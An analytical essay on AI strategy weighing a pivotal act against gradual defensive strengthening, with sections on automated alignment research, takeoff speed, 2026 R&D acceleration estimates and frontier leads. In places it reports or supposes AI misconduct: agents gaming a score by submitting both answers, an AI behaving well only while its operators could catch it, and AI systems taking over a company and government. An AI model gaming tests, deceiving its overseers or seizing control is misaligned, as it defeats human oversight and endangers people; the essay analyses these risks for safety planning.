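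The experiment supports Christiano on checking, since the researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. It also shows how checking can fail, because the agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, the agents submitted both possible answers to the test questions they were least sure of and saw which one raised the score.

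People still chose the problem and gave each agent a different starting direction, which helped a great deal. In April, the newsletter Import AI (2026) raised the question of when machines would be able to propose research directions effectively for themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) partly answered it in August in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They compared 30 searches that began from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well.

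Chen and colleagues studied ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce it by retraining a small model, with about 30 minutes on one chip per attempt. Each failure had three to five tests, which measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so doing well on one test was not enough. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. They also beat the model before retraining on a test the agents had never seen.

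Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also compares the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose ideas. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

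The most relevant result for both strategies is a case of a weaker model aligning a stronger one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a more cautiously titled revision of the same paper, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the released model. If this kept working from one generation to the next, it would be the feedback loop Carlsmith hopes for. But the audit covered only the ten known failures, and Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5.

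### The mistake of counting only what is easy to score

In all of these experiments on alignment failures, the agents had a score to raise, so the results don't measure how much AI can help with alignment as a whole. Wen and colleagues chose their problem partly because success was easy to measure, which they noted is not true of most alignment research. Nobody can optimize against a failure that is too new or rare to have a test, and such a failure may be the one that matters in a stronger system.

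Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the most developed version of this objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear standard of success. Alignment research depends on several fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Researchers cannot safely test a possibly misaligned AI by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they have to test something else and judge what the result implies.

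Even an AI with no hidden agenda could therefore mislead its developers. If they fail to find an alignment method and know it, they can still stop. A safety assessment that is convincing but wrong is worse. Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to catch in AI-written research, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no human would. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

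More evidence may not help if it all shares the same flaw. Suppose each of ten tests misses a misaligned system one time in five. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that a false assumption shared by all the tests makes them miss it, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, however many tests with that assumption the agents add.

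Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has objected that current models are poor at conceptual research. He argues that they improve fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that this mostly makes matters worse, because developers can probably automate AI research with such tasks, while alignment needs work that is hard to check. Defenders of automated research reply that many safety experiments need little computing power, so agents can try more ideas for the same money. That was true of the 30-minute experiments in August, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that harder failures may appear only over days of work, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

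The results still matter even though the tasks were easy to score, because finding attacks and repairing known faults are real parts of safety work. Agents that do them also leave people more time for the rest. A better test of whether AI helps with that other work would be to plant a serious error in a safety assessment and compare how often reviewers find it with and without AI help.

### How the answers change a and b

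If Yudkowsky is right that safe systems are useless, gradual strengthening needs an AI about as powerful as a pivotal act does. Then b is close to a, and the choice depends only on s and X.

If there is a usable sweet spot, b is well above a. b may even be higher than the chance of alignment alone, since people can get supervised work out of a misaligned AI that has no way to take over. In the 2026 experiments, systems that could not overpower humanity did useful alignment research, which supports putting b above a but gives little evidence about the size of the gap.

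Undetected errors lower both numbers. Suppose half of all candidate systems are aligned, and reviewers approve every aligned system and a tenth of the misaligned ones. An approved system is then aligned with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If persuasive but faulty research leads reviewers to approve half of the misaligned systems, that probability falls to about 67%.

Successful alignment research raises a as well as b, because a developer can use it to align the stronger system that a pivotal act requires. If five rounds of improvement separate the two systems, and each round preserves alignment with probability 95%, a is about 77% of b. In the base case, a pivotal act then needs about a 95% chance of working to be the better choice. If each round preserves alignment with probability 80%, a is a third of b, and even an act that was certain to work would be the worse choice.

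The advantage disappears if the incumbents must go through the same five rounds before the danger passes, though gradual strengthening may allow more time for each round.

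## How fast AI would improve after the first aligned system

If each round of improvement puts alignment at risk, it matters how long developers have between rounds. That depends on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. A fast takeoff would leave the world little time to strengthen its defenses, which is an argument for a pivotal act. But it would also leave the first developer little time to check the AI that is supposed to perform that act.

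### What counts as fast

People use "takeoff speed" in several senses, and they can agree about one while disagreeing about another. One sense is how long the takeoff lasts. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to AI Impacts' summary. Christiano, who is known for defending "slow" takeoff, expects a moderate one on this scale.

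In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. An economy that grows 3% a year needs about 23 years to double, so even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year for four years. A fast takeoff would be unlike most of economic history. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long, and found only two candidates, both before 3000 BC.

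A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can do any work humans do, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% of human output to 300%, because the total then rises from twice human output to four times. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only about 1% of human output. Over those four years, growth in AI output alone nearly doubled the total, and ordinary growth in human output supplied the rest. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, although AI went from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

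"Fast" can also mean that progress comes in sudden jumps, with one system far more capable than the one before. Whether progress is sudden is a separate question from how long it takes. AI could improve smoothly and still go from human to far superhuman level in three months, or it could get there in a few large jumps spread over ten years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both think that the last stretch, from AI that matches experts to AI that far exceeds them, could be short. They disagree about whether AI will improve in jumps and how much it will change the economy before that stretch. Christiano expects weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world before anyone builds a very powerful one. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everybody. Gradual strengthening relies on those weaker systems for most of the protection,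 so it can work only if Christiano is at least partly right about what comes before the last stretch.

### The debate of 2021

In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that affects the economy and military power nearly as much. One of his reasons was that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

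Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in September 2021, before his published discussion with Christiano. He granted that every powerful system has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions, and that the Wright brothers did not build prototypes that flew 80% slower.

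Yudkowsky expected this in AI because small differences can matter enormously near a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron can set off a reaction that releases more neutrons. The chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but if each leads to 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. He thought AI that improves itself would behave similarly. He also gave an example without feedback. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would catch it if it didn't, while an AI that can hide everything has no such reason. The AI's behavior would therefore change all at once, even though its ability to hide may have grown smoothly.

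The most contested evidence for abrupt improvement was human evolution. Chimpanzees share nearly all of our biology but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. He argued that a technology can change abruptly in ways nobody is optimizing for, but developers work directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. He added that if a general kind of intelligence is so valuable, developers will include it as early as they can, while it is still weak.

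Yudkowsky answered that the human case is still evidence about which designs are possible. A modest number of genetic changes turned a brain suited to a chimpanzee's life into one that could eventually build nuclear power plants. A small design change can therefore produce a huge gain in generality, and AI developers might find one too. Ngo examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and shifted only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

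The analogy with human evolution shows that such a step is possible. It says much less about how likely AI developers are to take it suddenly, because they have customers and competitors who pay for partial success, and nothing like that existed in evolution. Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that generality would first appear in a weak system. He worried about the period after that, when the developer could give the weak system 100 times as much computing power, which nobody could do for the first humans.

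Christiano's estimate starts from the point when AI has doubled the speed of AI research as a whole, after accounting for practical bottlenecks. The next doubling might then take six months and the one after that three. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so the first doublings would take something like a year rather than weeks. Yudkowsky did not see how anyone could measure AI progress well enough to say so.

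Christiano allowed one exception. He thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. This is a problem for any halt that eventually ends, and is one reason for a treaty to restrict chips and algorithm research as well as large training runs.

Some later evidence favors smooth progress over jumps. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked at the length of software tasks that AI can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. Progress had sped up, but without very large jumps, even though several companies had by then trained models much bigger than GPT-4. Progress in particular skills can be less smooth.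 The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a significant jump in leading models' ability to attack computer systems. The section on the predictions of 2022 covers who forecast better.

### The feedback loop in numbers

A short formula can express the disagreement about self-improvement. Let A be the capability of AI, measured by how much research it can do in a month on a fixed stock of chips, and let C be the total research effort put into improving it so far. Suppose A = Cʳ, where r describes how strongly capability responds to research effort. If r is 2, doubling C makes AI four times as capable, and if r is 0.5, doubling C makes it only about 1.4 times as capable.

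Once AI does all the research itself, the time for each doubling of A follows in three steps:

1. To double A, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last.
2. After each doubling, AI does research twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and covers six doublings, which make AI 64 times as capable.

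| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Six doublings | The sixth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 18 months | 1 month |
| 1 | 1.00 | 36 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 86 months | 26 months |

At r = 2 the formula produces infinitely many doublings within 21 months, which cannot happen. Eventually software reaches the limit of what the chips can do, and r falls, so the formula is only useful for the first few doublings.

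There is a threshold at r = 1, much like the one at 1.001 neutrons in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor. But six doublings take about 33 months if r is 1.05 and about 40 months if r is 0.95, so crossing the threshold hardly changes how fast AI improves over the next few years. This supports the claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that being smart enough to improve itself is not a crucial threshold for AI. It doesn't rule out other kinds of threshold, such as the ability to deceive operators completely.

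The formula doesn't make Christiano's view comfortable either. In his example, the doubling time falls from six months to three, which is a faster drop than it would be if r were 2. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, six of them would take less than a year.

### Whether chips set the limit

The calculation so far leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Suppose the speed of research is the square root of the product of AI labor and chips, a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives the two equal weight. If the number of chips stays the same, doubling AI labor speeds up research by only 41%. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2, rather than above 1 as before. At r = 2, six doublings take 36 months instead of 18. At r = 0.7, they take nearly 26 years.

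Chips could also be a stricter limit than that. Thomas Kwa considers the case where faster coding cannot make up for the other parts of a researcher's job, in an analysis that some colleagues at METR disagree with. If those other parts take half the working time, even instant coding can only double the output. One reader replied that faster coding let them test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. However, AI might get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments, a skill called research taste. IFP finds signs that this skill is also improving fast, though less clearly than coding.

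In principle, dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives an estimate of r. If better methods triple what a chip can do each year while research effort doubles, r is about 1.6. But companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so past growth does not show how much of the progress depended on the chips. The estimate may therefore be too high for a future in which AI labor multiplies and the number of chips barely changes.

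Published forecasts are often conditional on a particular answer to this question. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that a toy model of the loop by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a software-only singularity, a takeoff in which better software keeps accelerating progress without more chips. This condition assumes that r is above the threshold, so someone who doubts that learns little from the prediction. IFP considers it possible that full automation would only keep progress going at its present rate, or that a data shortage would slow it. AI might also keep improving at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without improving as much at messier ones.

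### What AI is doing to AI research now

By late 2026, AI had started to help improve AI, though people still supervised the process. IFP reports that with each recent model release, AI has taken over more research tasks that would previously have involved people. In a long-running Anthropic experiment on making AI training run faster, the company's models now clearly outperform people given the same amount of time.

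The rising share of the work AI does is not enough to determine how much faster the research goes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speedup directly. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

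The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference might mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. IFP notes that, as of August, independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup.

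METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration that remained in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers, so the public cannot check this guess. Anthropic's own account had been more reserved. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that in August the company publicly put the speedup at less than a factor of two, but called a higher factor plausible in the private version of the same report.

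Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. If both used to contribute equally and only methods have sped up, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts this factor at two to three. Better methods depend on labor and experiments. If those matter equally and the supply of chips limits the number of experiments, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The easy ideas run out after several months at the faster pace, which brings the estimate to about ten times.

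Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold speedup, which is close to Cotra's figure, but such self-reports may be too high. If AI did a quarter of everyone's work instantly and left the rest unchanged, output would rise by only a third. For the tenfold estimate to be right, AI must be greatly speeding up at least nine tenths of the work.

Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

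### The forecasts of late 2026

The METR report changed some forecasts sharply. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had barely moved. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

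They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They use the term to mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Together these forecasts imply a good chance that AI reaches the second milestone within months of the first, which is fast enough to matter for both strategies.

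Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when AI would become a superhuman researcher. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's account of its own work, and errors in those sources would carry over into the forecasts. The group also published quickly and allowed for errors in its modeling.

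Cotra also thinks METR's report suggests much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation, like Davidson's prediction, depends on AI getting better at research faster than new ideas become harder to find.

A simple METR forecast cited by IFP is less aggressive, with AI doing over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. Even then, AI would soon far exceed human experts only if r is high enough.

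Forecasts differ by several years because both r and the importance of chips are uncertain. Six doublings that began in December 2026 would finish in mid-2028 if r is 2 and chips do not matter, in late 2029 if r is 2 and chips matter as much as labor, and in early 2034 if r is 0.7 and chips do not matter. Data from a single year of partial automation are not yet enough to tell which case is right.

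### What speed does to each strategy

The main problem for gradual strengthening is that some protective work cannot be done at AI speed. Suppose that half of the two-year hardening time in the base case goes to work AI can do, such as repairing software, and half to work that moves at a human pace, such as construction and lawmaking. If AI does its half ten times faster, the hardening time drops to 1.1 years, and the chance that no later misaligned system ever wins rises from 73% to 87%. But the same acceleration also helps later developers. If they make four attempts a year instead of two, the chance falls back to 76%. With six attempts a year, it falls to 66%, which is lower than the original 73%.

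Defenders also need access to the better systems. IFP warns that automated research inside a leading company could widen the gap between the models it uses internally and those it offers to everyone else. Hospitals and power companies would then defend themselves with older AI, while the newest systems, including any misaligned one, were far more capable.

That widening gap makes a pivotal act look feasible. A developer whose AI improves twice as fast as anyone else's could become strong enough to act before others catch up, which raises s, the chance that the act works. But the developer also has to trust an AI that only recently became so strong. In the earlier example with five rounds of improvement, if haste lowers the chance of preserving alignment in each round from 95% to 80%, the chance of preserving it through all five falls from 77% to 33%. Raising s from 50% to 90% would not make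 up for that loss.

Checking takes time, however fast the research moves. Even with unusually good access, METR needed eleven weeks to assess one company. At r = 2 the fourth doubling takes about nine weeks, so by the end of a similar review at that stage, the newest system would be twice as capable as the one reviewed. A developer planning a pivotal act could pause then to check more carefully, but only while its lead lasted. Under gradual strengthening, many developers would have to slow down together.

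In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP proposes setting thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move its chips and staff to safety research, society's defenses, or wider use of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. A policy like this would make takeoff speed partly a choice and give both strategies more time for the work that AI cannot speed up.

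## How long the leader's advantage lasts and what it is worth

L is the front-runner's lead over the next developer. A pivotal act has to be finished within that time, while gradual strengthening can use it as a head start and continue afterward. The six-month value used for L in the model is not based on evidence.

### Looking back and looking forward

Most published gaps are the number of months since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current best. A developer with a deadline needs the forward gap instead, which is how long the follower will take to match what the leader has now.

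In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) worked out both gaps for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. American models had reached Kimi K3's level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But if past trends continued, Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.AI would not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, until late December. L stands for this kind of forward gap, which here is more than eight months, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5. It is less certain than the backward gap because it involves a forecast.

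Both gaps are measured from the day a model became public, but developers use their models before that. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement. A leader cannot see its rivals' internal models, so a company planning a pivotal act would not know how much time it had before they caught up.

The choice of test matters even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured models from DeepSeek and Z.AI, two Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) fixed its own tests before seeing any results, included some that are not public, and found a gap of about eight months.

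Old tests also stop showing differences between models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 98% on a set of high-school competition problems and Mythos Preview 95%, a difference within the margin of error. On rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. An average over many nearly solved tests can therefore make a large gap look small. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), Stanford put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Less than two weeks later, CAISI published its figure of eight months.

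### The gaps in 2026

How far open-weight models lag behind the leading model depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI measured the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. By this lenient test, open models were four months behind on average. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the gap grows to six months.

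The same data support a third answer, a gap of about seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of six to just over nine months. The average gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models.

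The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so comparisons of open with closed models and of China with the United States largely measure the same gap. The gap between the top two companies is much smaller. In Epoch AI's May data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, a lead of about ten weeks for OpenAI. The error ranges overlap almost completely, so the true difference could be zero. Anthropic's best model in that data appeared to be third, at 156.2. But scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not generally released, would have scored about 161, putting Anthropic first.

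| Who was behind whom | When | Backward gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google behind OpenAI, public models | May 2026 | About 2 months, possibly zero | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict test | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American models | Average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
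| GLM-5.2 behind American models | June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber skills | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 behind American models | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |

Kimi K3 caused the most excitement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten every American model at building the visible part of websites. scaling01 put it only about a month and a half behind on the index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had put the best open models at 54 points and the leading closed model at 60. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb converts the same index into months and gets a lag for open models of nearly ten months in December 2024 and about two to three and a half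 months more recently.

Kimi K3 did much worse in other fields. It solved about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, according to The Decoder, while some American models solved close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that British and American government testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never turned any of them into an attack that could run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so for about 20. For a developer who fears a hostile AI, this gap in cyberattack ability matters more than the gap in web design.

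In the model, L is the time until anybody else can build a comparable system. The next company to do so is probably American too, so it would be a mistake to use the American lead over China as L. A national lead of seven months helps the front-runner only if its domestic rivals merge with it or hold back, or if a government directs them all.

The window of three months to two years in Ngo and Yudkowsky is somewhat different, because it ends only when too many actors have AGI. It is better compared with the gap between closed and open models, which is four to nine months, toward the short end of the window.

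### From months to capability

A month is worth more when AI improves faster. If capability doubles every d months, and the follower goes through the same stages L months later, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable. A six-month lead is then worth:

- 1.4 times at d = 12
- 2 times at d = 6
- 4 times at d = 3
- 64 times at d = 1

The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled every four months according to scaling01, or every seven according to IFP. At those rates, a developer with a six-month lead would have AI that can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rivals' AI can. That would be a valuable commercial advantage, but it is hard to see how anyone could use it to take control of the world.

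The factor also depends on what one measures. CAISI scores models on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds were about 14 times as high (11 to 18 times, given the error ranges). On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Measured by task length, the same eight-month gap would be a factor of only 2.2 to 4. Neither factor measures how much more power the leader has, which is what the dispute is about.

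If AI research accelerates itself, d shrinks during the takeoff, and a lead of the same length becomes more valuable. Under the formula from the previous section with r = 2, a leader six months ahead of a follower on the same path is twice as capable as the follower when the leader completes its first doubling. A year later, when the leader completes its sixth, it is about 11 times as capable.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

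Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead of ordinary length could be decisive even in a slow takeoff, without a sudden jump in technology. He was responding to the many people who had come to think that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's early picture, in which one project's AI suddenly leaves everyone else behind, was unrealistic because technology rarely jumps.

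Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) restates the argument in its best form. A soft takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. For much of history, being 30 years ahead in technology was probably not enough to conquer everyone else, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it probably was. So the lead an actor needs seems to shrink as progress speeds up. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead becomes a lead of 0.3 to 3 years. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and one of them might keep its lead for the few years that matter.

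Kokotajlo then found a mistake in the last step, a step that critics of the original post had attacked without quite identifying what was wrong with it. He had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, so they need three years to catch up. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year and catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

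He compared two developers to identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. Kokotajlo wrote that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", at least when many developers share in the progress.

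The leader's capability advantage, 2^(L/d), grows if each developer speeds up only through its own AI, because d falls while L stays fixed. If the acceleration comes from shared ideas, L falls along with d, and the advantage stays about the same. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is some evidence for the first case, because METR found a smaller speedup when it included other companies' models.

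A reader of the review suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and might not speed up as much as research does, which would favor the leader. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure that this would outweigh the shrinkage. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he did not expect a company to do it. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", probably after its own AI systems had taken over the company. He also guessed that having 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would be enough for one company to gain a decisive advantage.

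A company that carries out a pivotal act, using its lead to stop everyone else, needs something close to the advantage that Christiano attributes only to states.

### How rivals catch up

Rivals can learn from a leader's product without access to its inner workings. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model on them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a Chinese model.

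An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Either way, distillation helps a follower stay close more than it helps anyone overtake, because it requires a better model to learn from. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much of it would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

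Theft of a model's weights would be far worse for the leader. The thief would have the whole model, so the forward gap would drop to zero on the day of the theft, although the thief would still need chips to run many copies. IFP wants the American government to agree on security guidelines for weights and test them in a government facility.

Ideas also spread through papers and employees who change jobs, and cheaper training lets more people use them. Epoch AI estimates that Z.AI trained GLM-4.7, released in December 2025, with about 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. GLM-4.7 scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Anthropic had used about 7.5 times as many operations ten months earlier. Part of the saving may come from distillation, but developers behind the leader benefit either way. According to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web, American private investment in AI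 is 23 times the Chinese level, and it has produced a lead of months.

Open weights spread these gains beyond the companies that train models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it planned to release the weights within two weeks. Axios noted that this would let companies and governments customize the model and run it on their own systems. Nobody can take back weights once people have downloaded them, and CAISI warns that users who run a model themselves can remove its safeguards. Many of these users could modify a frontier model even though few could train one from scratch.

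### What keeps rivals back

Secrecy protects a lead most directly, since nobody can distill a model they cannot query. But Kokotajlo noted that a company that does not sell its innovations loses revenue and may fall behind competitors that do. He also thought that leaders could slow others down by lobbying for regulation, and that being known as the leader attracts talent and money.

Secrecy also keeps the best AI from defenders, so withholding a model may lengthen the hardening time, H, as well as L. One compromise is to give the model only to selected defenders.

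Governments can restrict chips. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Z.AI had missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release still arrived equally far behind the frontier, a one-year gap would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three.

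These delays suggest that scaling01 was somewhat optimistic in forecasting in July that Z.AI would match Mythos Preview by the end of December. But distillation controls and chip rules mainly slow Chinese developers and do little to widen the gap between two American companies.

### Spending the lead on safety

A leader can use its spare months to check its AI more carefully, but each month it uses for this brings its rivals a month closer. If it stops advancing for three months, it loses 16% of its relative capability at d = 12 and seven eighths at d = 1. So a fast takeoff makes a lead more valuable, but it also means the leader loses more of its relative capability by being cautious.

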